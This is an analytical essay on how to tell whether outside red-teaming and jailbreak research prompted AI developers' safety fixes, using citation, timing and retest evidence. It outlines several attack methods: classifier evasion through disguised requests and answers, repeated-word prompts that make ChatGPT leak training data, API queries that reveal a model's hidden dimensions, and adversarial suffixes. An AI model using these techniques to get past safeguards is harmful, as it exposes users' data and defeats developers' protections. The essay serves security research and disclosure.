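Outside researchers also publish defences, which a developer can borrow as easily as it can respond to an attack. For example, Sharma and colleagues supported their own answer-checking classifier by citing an outside paper by Kim and colleagues, which had argued that filtering a model's answers would deal with many common jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues did not say that the idea came from that paper.

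The same question applies even more strongly to the newer Anthropic system, which depends on a probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe to give most weight to the parts of an answer that it rated most likely to be harmful. They described this as "closely related" to a method that McKenzie and colleagues, who are not among the Anthropic authors, published in 2025. They also listed differences, such as their need to judge an answer while the model is still writing it.

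Probes trained with neither this weighting nor a second step that smooths out isolated spikes let more attacks through than any other version in that comparison. If Anthropic's staff got the weighting from McKenzie and colleagues, then outside research made a measurable contribution to a safeguard now in use.

But the Anthropic team could have written "closely related" whether they adapted the published method or came up with their own and found the similar paper when they reviewed the literature. Anthropic staff had also published their own work on low-compute classifiers of this kind in 2025, so internal work is a serious rival explanation.

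The system also saves money with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. OpenAI had described a two-tier system in its GPT-5 card five months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite and quote that card, but they discuss it as related work and stress that OpenAI's first tier screens for conversations about biology, while Anthropic's screens for jailbreak attempts.

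Much of the new system's improvement is that it needs less computing power and refuses less ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs about one fortieth of the computing power of their first replacement for the 2025 design. In a trial, it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, against 0.38% for the 2025 version. Both changes make a safeguard easier to deploy, so an outside idea that led to either could do as much for safety as an outside attack. Someone who counts only references to attacks will miss this contribution.

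### Findings without a reference

The best-documented link between a weakness and a fix in the sample involves no outside citation. Cunningham and colleagues started from two weaknesses in the 2025 system, which checked requests and answers separately. Attackers exploited one by hiding a harmful request from the request classifier, and the other by disguising the answer so that it looked harmless to the answer classifier.

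To fix this, they replaced the classifier that read requests with one that reads the answer together with the request, and they tested it alone. In red-teaming of the old system, participants found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. With the new classifier they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. They count a jailbreak as serious if it gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

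It is much less clear who found the two weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues credit "our additional testing" and cite no outside paper for either one. Anthropic's testing includes many outsiders, so the discovery may not have been purely internal. The company ran its bounty programme through HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, and Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US government institutes and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system.

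In their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues listed the techniques that bounty participants had tried, including disguised text and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Both resemble the weaknesses that Cunningham and colleagues described a year later. Sharma and colleagues had also trained the original request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Anthropic's staff therefore knew about disguised answers by January 2025, and outsiders had been trying similar techniques on the company's system. A reader cannot tell from the two papers whose attempts exposed the weakness that prompted the redesign.

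Outsiders' work can enter the safeguards even more directly, as training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, and say they kept only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. This implies that other red-teamers' work had been. If some of those others were bounty participants, their attacks helped to train the safeguard, and readers could not learn their names from the references.

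Credit can also become vaguer over time. In 2025, one participant's report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. When Sharma and colleagues investigated, they found an error in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers, which let through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after a classifier had flagged an answer. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues write that during development and human red-teaming "we discovered that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks". If they mean the same incident, then within a year the company was describing a lesson from an outsider's report as its own.

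Another finding appears only in a footnote. After building the first version of the cascade, Anthropic learned that expert red-teamers outside its bounty programme, whom the footnote does not identify, had found universal jailbreaks for it with a lot of effort and automated tools. The production system came next and was more robust, but the main reason given for its design is cost. The jailbreaks may or may not have influenced it.

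### Why developers leave things out

The reference list in OpenAI's GPT-5 card also omits an outside finding described in the text, because there was no paper to cite. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of OpenAI's safeguards, and that OpenAI was patching it.

OpenAI bases its claim of greater robustness for Astra on offline tests and on "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". "Remediation" suggests that staff fixed some of what testers found. But the phrase covers employees and outsiders together, so it cannot support a claim about either group alone.

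Secrecy explains some of this. OpenAI says its account of GPT-5's biological safeguards is the public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers. Sharma and colleagues also left out some details of their method to protect the system. A developer who names the paper behind a fix gives attackers a hint about where to look for variations. Developers may therefore be least willing to explain the fixes that respond most closely to an outside report.

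References can also mislead in the other direction, because developers write their documents after the work and sometimes revise them. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. On 24 April 2026 OpenAI added a section on monitoring the model's reasoning to its system card, with new references. Two of these are papers that did not exist when GPT-5 was released, so they cannot have influenced its development. Neither is about jailbreaks, but the example shows why an investigator should check the dates of references before drawing conclusions from them.

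Economists face a similar problem when they use patents' references to scientific papers to trace how knowledge spreads, because a lawyer or patent examiner may have added a reference to a paper the inventor never read. But patents are a better record in one respect, because US applicants must disclose relevant earlier work they know about. A missing reference is therefore at least some evidence that they did not know of the work. AI developers have no such duty when they write system cards, so a missing reference there is almost no evidence that outside work went unused.

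## The order and timing of reports and fixes

Citations are a patchy record, so researchers who claim credit for a fix often point to dates instead. Four dates matter: when the researchers found the weakness, when they told the developer, when the developer fixed it, and when the researchers published. A report that arrived after the fix was complete fails the hoop test, so it can't have caused the fix. If the fix came soon after the report, the report may have caused it.

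How soon a fix must follow a report to suggest that the report caused it depends on how likely the developer was to fix the weakness anyway. For each of the two monthly chances in the time-gained model, the table gives the probability that staff would happen to fix the weakness shortly after an outside report that none of them had read.

| Monthly chance of an unprompted fix | Within 5 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
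|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 49% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 2% | 6% |

A fix within five days of a report would be an unlikely coincidence even at an attentive company, and a fix within one business day, which OpenAI has reported in one case, would be an even less likely one. Over 90 days, a common deadline in coordinated disclosure, an attentive company has about an even chance of fixing the weakness without reading the report.

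### Stealing part of a model

The clearest dated case is an attack that extracted parts of models, not a jailbreak. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how sending many queries through the programming interface revealed the hidden dimensions of commercial language models. For under $20, the attack also copied the final layer of two older OpenAI models. It depended on an optional feature of the interface and was about ten times cheaper when customers could combine that feature with another. Google and OpenAI responded by changing their interfaces. Customers could notice these changes, so they are easier to date than a retrained classifier.

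The blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) gives the researchers' timeline. They had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They built a working version in November and notified the companies in December. Google changed its service after a standard 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI followed shortly after, on 3 March 2024, and the researchers then published.

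If this account is exact, the changes came very close together. The 90 days that began at the start of December ended on 29 February, so Google made its change between then and 3 March. If each company had a 20% chance per month of making the change unprompted, the chance that a given company would do so in those four days is about 3%, and the chance that both would is below 0.1%. The researchers had set the deadline, so two fixes right after it are good evidence that their notices determined when the companies acted. This calculation assumes the companies acted independently. They may have talked to each other, but the notices would probably have prompted any such talks.

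OpenAI's *Changelog*, its public list of interface changes, shows that the company added one of the two features to its chat models on 15 December 2023. If the timeline is exact, the notice had already arrived by 4 December. OpenAI would probably not have extended these features if it had already been planning to restrict them for security reasons, so the addition counts against the idea that internal hardening was under way. The timing also suggests that the notice took a while to reach the engineers responsible.

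The report reached OpenAI. The company gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack its models, confirmed their measurements, and asked them not to publish the dimensions of its newer models. The researchers write that both companies changed their interfaces "in response to our attack".

Customers also dated the change without help from either company. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone whose code had stopped working put the change at 3 March. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a customer put it at about 4 March. A second participant attributed the change to a different paper, by some of the same researchers, until the customer pointed out that that paper had come out the previous November.

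The dates are much less help in working out what OpenAI would have done without the report. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, independently found the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected data from OpenAI's service between 1 and 19 February 2024, before OpenAI's fix, and published in March. Without Carlini's group, OpenAI could therefore have learned of the weakness from another outside group within weeks, so the first report may have gained very little time.

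OpenAI might also have ignored the second paper. Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies did not need to change anything, because the weakness did little harm and let customers check which model they were getting. The second discovery strengthens the case that outside research as a whole caused the change, since two outside groups found the problem and no company is known to have found it first. But it also suggests that the weakness was fairly easy to find, as Carlini and colleagues say, and that OpenAI's staff or a malicious attacker might have found it next.

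Earlier in 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining a similar pair of features, which Carlini and colleagues describe as the same type of defence. Their paper had also suggested a restriction of this kind, so OpenAI may have taken the form of its fix from them or from its own past practice.

Nine of the paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, so Google was largely acting on its own employees' findings. Only one author worked at OpenAI, so the same notice counts as mostly external there.

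### Training data from ChatGPT

One case is harder to judge because nobody recorded exactly when the fix came. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that certain repetitive prompts made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and reproduce text it had been trained on, including people's contact details. This is a privacy weakness rather than a jailbreak.

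*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post by the researchers, gives their account of the timeline. One of them noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on a different paper. They realised on 31 July that the text came from training data, sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

The best evidence about the fix comes from Dropbox, the file-storage company, which uses OpenAI's models in its products. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two members of its security staff, describe a filter that rejected prompts of the published kind. They write in one place that OpenAI introduced it after the paper on those prompts came out, and in another that it was in place by the time of publication. Their dated tests narrow the timing a little. Such prompts still worked on 26 October 2023, and OpenAI's interface rejected one on 4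 January 2024, so the filter appeared between 57 and 127 days after the private report.

Publication, on 28 November, falls in the middle of that period. If OpenAI introduced the filter before then, it was probably acting on the private report. If it did so afterwards, it may have been reacting to press coverage or to users copying the method. The research could be credited with some influence in either case, but researchers deciding whether to report privately or publish need to know what prompted the filter.

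The fix also reached different products at different times. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that, after publication, ChatGPT began to flag the request as a violation of its terms. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* found no explicit ban in those terms, and OpenAI declined to comment. In The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a journalist still got similar behaviour from an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud service, though he could not tell whether the output was training data.

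OpenAI may also have learned of the problem from someone else. Dropbox found a related weakness in April 2023 and wrote about it publicly that summer. Nasr and colleagues note that several independent researchers came across the same odd behaviour in early August, and that at least one posted about it. OpenAI received the draft weeks later.

But those researchers did not realise that the model was repeating its training data, so whether this was parallel discovery depends on whether the weakness is defined as the odd behaviour or the data leak. Other people found the odd behaviour in less than a month. As far as Nasr and his co-authors could tell, nobody else had noticed how much training data the model leaked, in what they guessed was over a billion hours of use. Any estimate of how soon OpenAI would have found the weakness by itself depends on the same definition.

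In a later case, from Dropbox, the report and the fix were much closer together. Dropbox staff found that a variant of the published prompts got past the filter on 8 and 9 January 2024, and they reported it on 24 January. By 29 January, OpenAI's interface was rejecting the variant. Under the assumptions in the table, the probability of the two falling this close together by coincidence is 4% or less.

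OpenAI released an updated preview of its GPT-4 Turbo model on 25 January, inside those five days, but the interface was rejecting the prompts outright, which points to a change in the filter rather than a better model. OpenAI also confirmed that Dropbox had found real vulnerabilities. Dropbox's report very probably caused OpenAI to make this fix when it did.

The first filter blocked the form of prompt that Nasr and colleagues had emphasised but missed the close variant that Dropbox then used. A team that had studied the problem independently might have blocked a different set of prompts, so the match gives some reason to think that the paper influenced the form of the fix. It is weaker evidence than a copied spelling mistake, since the published form was also the simplest one to block. Nasr and colleagues had warned in their blog post that a filter of this kind would be easy to build and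 would leave the underlying vulnerability in place.

Dropbox had also reported that some requests could keep OpenAI's servers busy for a very long time. OpenAI did not confirm this as a bug, but by 29 January it had added a time limit. A developer that does not accept a report may therefore still have acted on it.

### Release calendars and silent updates

Dates are weaker evidence that a report caused a fix when the developer changes its models often. Between 3 March and 6 August 2026, OpenAI listed a new or updated general-purpose text model on ten different dates. A researcher who reported a weakness on a random day in that period would have waited about 13 days on average for the next model, and at most 38. If one of those models resisted the attack, the improvement would look like a prompt response even if nobody had read the report.

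A new model may also combine different training data, retrained classifiers and new limits, so problems reported months apart may appear to have been fixed on the same day. A delay can also make a report look irrelevant even though it prompted the fix, for example if staff train a model against the reported attack in April and the company launches it in July.

Even the interface change of March 2024 may have been released together with other changes. The forum customer who dated it to about 4 March also noticed that OpenAI now returned the model's probabilities for 20 possible next words instead of five. OpenAI seems to have restricted one use of these figures and expanded another at about the same time. Anyone who saw only the two changes might have taken them for a routine redesign.

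OpenAI's changelog lists even a small image-processing bug fixed in March 2026. But its entries for March 2024 do not mention the interface change, and those for the preceding winter do not mention the prompt filters or the time limit. Without an announcement, outsiders can only date a fix to the period between the last time the attack worked and the first time it failed, which was 70 days in the ChatGPT case.

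Finlayson and colleagues proposed a better way to spot silent updates. Every model leaves a mathematical signature in the probabilities it returns, and a customer who collects enough of these probabilities can compare signatures over time. If the outputs change but the signature does not, the company has probably altered hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If both change, it has probably retrained the whole model. But OpenAI's fix of 3 March made the probabilities more expensive to collect, which also made it harder for outsiders to date later fixes.

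Jailbreak fixes are usually harder to date than either of these cases, because developers make many of them in the model and its classifiers, which outsiders can barely inspect. System cards do not always help. OpenAI, for example, published its GPT-5 card before it finished patching the UK institute's jailbreak. The June 2026 jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 has a better public record.

### Embargoes

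Under coordinated disclosure, the public usually sees the fix before the paper, whatever caused the fix. In the model-stealing case, OpenAI made its change on 3 March and the paper came out later that month. A reader who applied the hoop test to those public dates alone would wrongly rule out the paper as a cause.

For the same reason, publication shortly after a fix is weak evidence of what prompted the fix. Carlini and colleagues worked with the affected companies to make sure protections were in place before they published. OpenAI asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing but allowed it to publish after 55, when the filter had already changed. In both cases the fix helped determine the date of publication.

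The date that matters is the date of the private report, which often only the researcher and the company know. Researchers can make their claims much easier to check by publishing the exact dates when they reported the attack, when it last worked and when it first failed. In the model-stealing case, "December" was precise enough only because the deadline happened to fall so close to the fixes. A non-disclosure agreement may prevent a researcher from publishing any of these dates.

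An embargo can also hide one group's report from another. Finlayson and colleagues were collecting their data while Carlini's group was keeping quiet about the same weakness. If both groups had reported privately, each could have seen a fix soon afterwards and believed that its own report had caused it.

### Reports that led to nothing

In the model-stealing case and both ChatGPT cases, the developer made a fix. Researchers have a good reason to publish a timeline when their report led to a fix, but may have little to publish when they got no reply, as some say happened to them. Reports therefore probably lead to fixes less often than the published cases suggest.

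This effect could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders report 50 weaknesses and developers fix 20 of them within 90 days. If researchers publish timelines only for those 20, readers see a fix after every report, although the true rate is 40%. Suppose also that developers fix 35% of similar weaknesses within 90 days when nobody has reported them. The reports then raised the rate by only five percentage points, and most of the 20 fixes would have happened anyway.

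A useful record would list every report with its date, the developer's reply, the result of a repeat test after 90 days, and whether the product had the weakness at all. Carlini's group sent its findings to several companies whose services were not vulnerable to the attack. Anthropic, for example, was safe because it had never offered the feature the attack relied on. Those companies had nothing to fix, so counting them as unresponsive would be wrong.

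The rate at which unreported weaknesses disappear is harder to measure, but researchers already have some of the information because they often know about a weakness for weeks before they report it. Nasr and colleagues waited 50 days, from 11 July to 30 August. If OpenAI had fixed the weakness in that time, the researchers would have had nothing to report, and the case probably wouldn't have been recorded. Every weakness that researchers do report was still unfixed after this wait, which makes it look as if developers never fix anything unprompted.

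Researchers could correct this by logging each weakness on the day they find it and testing it again just before they report it. If 30 out of 100 logged weaknesses no longer worked after 50 days, the monthly chance of a fix without a report would be about 19%, close to the upper row of the table. If only three no longer worked, the chance would be about 2%, close to the lower row. Other outsiders might have prompted some of these fixes, but the log would still replace the least certain number in the calculation with a measured one.

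## Repeated tests of deployed models

Dates can show when a weakness disappeared, but measuring how much of it disappeared requires running the attack again. A researcher who kept the prompts from an old paper can try them on the current model, along with unpublished variants, and compare the success rates.

She usually learns more from the variants than from the originals. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI's filter stopped the published prompt but let a variant through, and the variant's success gave some reason to think staff had worked from the paper.

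### Narrow and broad fixes

Suppose a researcher publishes ten prompts that all use one trick. She withholds ten more that use the same trick in different words and ten that use unrelated tricks. All thirty work when she publishes, and she tests them again three months later.

| Published prompts | Unpublished variants | Unrelated prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Work | Work | Staff blocked the published examples |
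| Fail | Fail | Work | Staff fixed the underlying weakness, which they may have learned about from the paper, from someone else or from their own tests |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Staff strengthened the safeguards generally, or replaced the model |
| Work | Work | Work | Nobody fixed anything |

If only the published prompts stop working, the fix is hard to explain without the paper, because the developer's own testers would have had to choose the same ten prompts by chance. If every version of the trick stops working, the paper is only one of several possible causes.

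The hypotheses here are those of the earlier worked example, which gave "outside" a prior probability of 0.30. If a narrow fix has a likelihood of 0.4 under "outside" and 0.05 under each rival, finding one raises the probability of "outside" from 0.30 to about 0.77. If a fix for the whole family of prompts has a likelihood of 0.4 under "outside" and 0.5 under each rival, finding one lowers the probability slightly, from 0.30 to about 0.26.

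Retests are therefore best at detecting the influence of outside research where it did the least good. A developer that studies a paper and fixes the weakness properly leaves less evidence of the paper's influence than one that blocks ten strings of text.

As in the ChatGPT case, even a narrow fix doesn't show whether staff based it on a private report, the paper, or traffic from users who copied the paper's methods.

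### The adversarial suffixes of 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described an automated way to generate text strings that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. They reported success rates of up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Before publishing, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

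A program generates the suffixes, so anyone who has the method can make new ones. A filter that recognised only the suffixes printed in the paper would stop people who copied them but not people who ran the program again. Someone who retested only the printed suffixes would then wrongly conclude that the weakness had gone.

Zou and colleagues doubted that such repairs would work, because similar attacks on image-recognition systems were still widespread after years of research. They urged developers to consider alternatives to patching models that have already learned harmful content.

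Three years later, the attacks still work, but less well against commercial models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI discussed strings that attackers develop using one model's internals and then try on another company's model. According to the episode's notes, these strings now transfer less reliably because companies' training methods have diverged.

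If that is right, a suffix from 2023 might fail on a 2026 model because of training changes that staff made for other reasons, even if nobody at the company had tried to stop it. A researcher could easily mistake this for a response to the paper, particularly if she had no record of whether other old attacks had also become less effective over the same period.

Different starting rates also make the companies' improvements hard to compare. If a retest found a success rate of 1% on every company's current model, OpenAI would appear to have improved by about 83 percentage points and Anthropic by about one. Anthropic's staff might have worked just as hard, but they had almost no room to improve on this attack.

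Zou and colleagues also made the effect of their work harder to measure by warning all four companies before publication. This was sensible for security, but it meant that none of the four could serve as an uninformed comparison.

### Time to jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute mostly measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives more detail on the rise from ten minutes to over seven hours that Davies described. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The later model required a new attack instead of a public one, and the institute estimates that breaking it took about 40 times as much effort.

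The institute doesn't name the models, describing them only as two leading systems from 2024–2025. The UK government announced the result as a rise "between model generations", which sounds like two versions of one product, but the institute's description would also fit models from two different companies. In that case, some of the gap may have existed between the companies all along. Davies said that the latest models from different developers took his team from about 30 minutes to about five hours, a roughly tenfold difference between developers at the same point in time.

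Part of the increase also comes from the experts no longer being able to use a public attack. Suppose they would have needed three hours (an invented figure) to develop a new attack on the earlier model. Closing off the public attack would then account for the 18-fold rise from ten minutes to three hours. Everything else the company did would account for the rise from three hours to seven, a little over twofold.

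On those numbers, most of the gain would come from blocking an attack that was already public, and whoever published it might deserve some of the credit. But the institute has not published an estimate of how long a new attack would have taken on the earlier model, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the gain actually came from blocking the public one.

Davies argues that investment, rather than smarter models, drove the gain, and cites the institute's competition with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. A model's general ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition tested AI agents, so its attacks differed from those in the biology tests, but it is reasonable evidence that developers can't simply wait for better models to resist jailbreaks.

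That investment could still have gone into fixing what outsiders found. The UK AI Security Institute lists "increased effort towards discovering and rapidly remediating universal jailbreaks" among the reasons for the progress, but does not say who discovered the jailbreaks.

The institute's more recent figures mostly concern cyberattacks. In spring 2026, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

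The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor. Penligent also reports that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks the institute had reported, and that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. If this summary is accurate, the result resembles the narrow fix in the table above, and the institute's reports very probably prompted it.

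The six-hour result in 2026 doesn't mean that progress stopped after the seven-hour result in 2025, because the tests covered different subjects. Outside biology, Davies's team had needed only about ten minutes on one earlier model. The testers' methods and access have also changed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI has also given the institute access that ordinary attackers lack, including to prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its monitoring models.

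If testers improve as fast as safeguards do, the time needed to jailbreak a model will stay the same even though last year's methods would now fail. Davies expects attacks to keep growing more complex. The institute could separate the two trends by running its newest method on both an old model and a new one, if it does so before the developer withdraws the old model.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

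FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard avoids some of these problems because it uses one set of attacks for every company. Timm and colleagues built 1,500 attacks from their 67 components. They combined components at random for 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. They tried every attack on a small sample of harmful requests, dropped those that worked less than half the time, and repeated this with a larger sample. They then ran the remaining attacks on 72 requests in each area. They tested the models in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026, and FAR.AI published the results on 29 July.

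| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

A result of zero doesn't mean the models are secure. If about three in every 1,000 random combinations worked, a tester who tried 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of finding none. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, including the automated search that Zou and colleagues used, because running them across so many requests would cost too much. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show how well today's models resist the 2023 attack.

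The test is also too easy to show whether the two stronger companies improved. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had no universal jailbreaks either.

The contrast between companies is more useful for attribution. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find some of the attack components in about fifteen minutes of searching. FAR.AI adds that developers have publicly described defences against all the weaknesses it found. All four companies could read the same research, but only two released models that resisted these attacks, so published research was not enough by itself to make a model robust.

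The published attacks may still have been necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI might have built weaker safeguards without them, but the leaderboard has no comparison case because both companies had access to the attacks.

Some jailbreak research is also private. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks privately, and the two whose continuing collaborations the UK institute has written about. The companies whose models held up thus seem to be the ones that invite the most private reports. Those reports may have made the difference, or companies that take jailbreaks seriously may both fix them and ask for more reports. Four companies are too few to tell, and the contrast in private access may be smaller than it looks, because Davies said that his team has worked with most of the leading developers.

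Comparing subjects within one company removes some of these differences. Gemini and Grok were much harder to jailbreak on biology than on chemical, radiological, nuclear or explosives requests, although staff at both companies had access to the same research in every area. In The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave attributes this to developers starting with biology, where their voluntary commitments were concentrated, and to safeguards taking about a year to mature. He also thinks the line between harmless and harmful requests is clearer in biology. Neither explanation depends much on who discovered the attacks.

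Some of the apparent strength in biology may come from grading errors. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders and checked them against human judgments of 600 answers. The graders rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but they missed about a third of the real successes in biology, compared with about 11% in cyber. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on biology, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses must have been uneven, since the graders recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but they still make the fall to none on Grok 4.5 less certain.

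### A model that improved quickly

Grok has since improved, at least on some measures, but the reason is unclear. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published on 1 September, claims substantial gains in refusal and biosecurity for Grok 4.6 over Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac, two weeks after FAR.AI published its leaderboard.

As evidence, xAI cites a LatchBio test that hides hazards inside what look like ordinary biology tasks. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model scored above 50% on both. The test measures whether a model notices a disguised hazard, which overlaps only partly with resisting a jailbreak. It also covers only biology, the one area where FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. The result therefore can't show whether xAI fixed what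 FAR.AI found.

F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, publishes broader monthly security scores. In July, Grok 4.3 scored 16.25, the lowest of the latest flagship models, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. In August, F5 Labs added Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its table and Claude Fable 5 at the top, which matches FAR.AI's ranking. In a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a model listed as Grok 4.7 High is third, with 93.31.

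FAR.AI's report, which frontier companies had received unredacted, is an obvious possible cause of this jump, since xAI had the most to fix. But F5's own low scores, a better training process or embarrassment at coming last could also explain it. The word "High" also suggests that F5 ran the newer model at a high reasoning setting, and Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

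A model's F5 score can also change while its name stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 93.08 in the July table to 98.00 in the later one. Either Anthropic strengthened its safeguards without renaming the model or F5 changed the test. If F5 changed the test, Grok's two scores are not strictly comparable.

In a more specific retest, FAR.AI could run the jailbreaks from its unredacted report on the newest Grok, along with new combinations it has shown to no one. If only the reported ones failed, the report would be the likely cause. If both failed, a general effort at xAI would be at least as likely a cause.

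### A study that could isolate the effect

None of these tests includes a set of similar attacks that the developer had not heard about. Researchers could create one by choosing at random which of their findings to report first.

Suppose the group has 40 jailbreaks that work on one company's model. It randomly picks 20 to report to the company and withholds the other 20 for 90 days. It measures each jailbreak's success rate on the day of the report and again 90 days later, just before it reports the rest. The results below are invented.

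| | Day of the report | 90 days later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported jailbreaks | 60% | 15% | −45 points |
| Jailbreaks not yet reported | 60% | 40% | −20 points |

The success rate of the unreported jailbreaks fell by 20 points because of the company's general work or its staff's own discoveries. The reported jailbreaks would presumably have fallen by the same amount without the reports, so the reports account for the remaining 25 points of their 45-point drop. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Without the unreported group, the researchers would have attributed all 45 points to the reports.

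Drawing lots matters because researchers tend to report their best findings first, and a company may fix those soonest anyway. With only 40 jailbreaks, the groups may still differ by chance, so the researchers should also match them on severity.

Repeated tests of cyber jailbreaks could use the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale once the Forum has finished it. Tom's Hardware lists its four components as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, each rated from zero to three. Ease of discovery matters most for attribution, because a company's own testers are more likely to find easily discovered jailbreaks without outside help.

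The groups also need similar starting rates. If general hardening halves the success rate of every attack and the reports have no effect, reported attacks that start at 80% fall by 40 points, while the others, starting at 40%, fall by 20. The calculation then wrongly attributes the 20-point difference to the reports.

A good engineer who reads 20 reports will also block attacks similar to the reported ones. If this explains half of the 20-point fall among the unreported jailbreaks, the true effect of the reports is 35 points rather than 25. The researchers can reduce the problem by randomly choosing whole families of attacks to report. This would be hard to do with FAR.AI's jailbreaks, because the 385 that worked on Grok 4.5 reuse the same few dozen components. Attacks from distant families are also less alike to begin with, so using more distant families limits the spread of fixes but weakens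 the comparison.

**Leaks between developers.** Using a second company's model as the comparison can be misleading even if the researchers have told that company nothing, because companies share information about vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. Suppose the success rate of the reported jailbreaks falls by 45 points at the first company, and from 60% to 30% at the second because somebody passed them on. Researchers who subtract the second fall from the first will estimate the effect at the first company as only 15 points. To check for a leak, they can test all 40 jailbreaks at the second company. If the 20 reported to its competitor fall much further than the other 20, the second company has probably heard about them.

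Whenever the researchers run an unreported jailbreak on the live service, the company's staff may notice and fix it. The unreported group then improves because of outside research, but the calculation counts the improvement as one that would have happened anyway. Testing less often reduces this risk.

The company may launch a new model during the 90 days. If the new model weakens reported and unreported attacks equally, the subtraction still works. But if it stops nearly all of them, both groups' success rates end near zero and the study finds almost no effect, even if the reports had protected users for two months before the launch. Weekly tests would detect that earlier protection, but they would also give the company more chances to notice the unreported attacks.

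**Unreliable graders.** Across all five areas, FAR.AI's graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At these error rates, the measured change is about 74% of the true change (100% minus both error rates), so a real effect of 25 points would appear as about 18.5. Error rates that stay the same from test to test shrink an effect without creating one, and the researchers can correct for them.

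Grading errors that change between the two tests are worse. Some models no longer refuse outright but reply politely with something harmless, such as a list of licensed pyrotechnicians for a question about explosives. As Gleave pointed out, a grader that only checks whether the reply begins by agreeing will count such a reply as a successful attack. If the company taught its model to answer the reported jailbreaks in this way, that grader would miss the fix. People should check a sample of answers from both groups and both dates by hand, without knowing which group each answer came from.

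The sample of 40 jailbreaks is also small. Sending each one thousands of times measures its own success rate precisely but gives little information about how other jailbreaks would have fared. If the change in success rate varies between jailbreaks with a standard deviation of 30 points, two groups of 20 give a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 44 points around the estimate of 25. Two groups of 80 narrow it to about 16 to 34. Few research teams have 160 distinct working jailbreaks for one well-defended model, so the study would be easiest to run on the models with the weakest safeguards.

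The result would also apply only to the company studied. Gleave has described taking what FAR.AI considered a serious universal jailbreak to one developer, which said fixing it was not on its roadmap, while another developer treated the same kind of finding as its highest priority.

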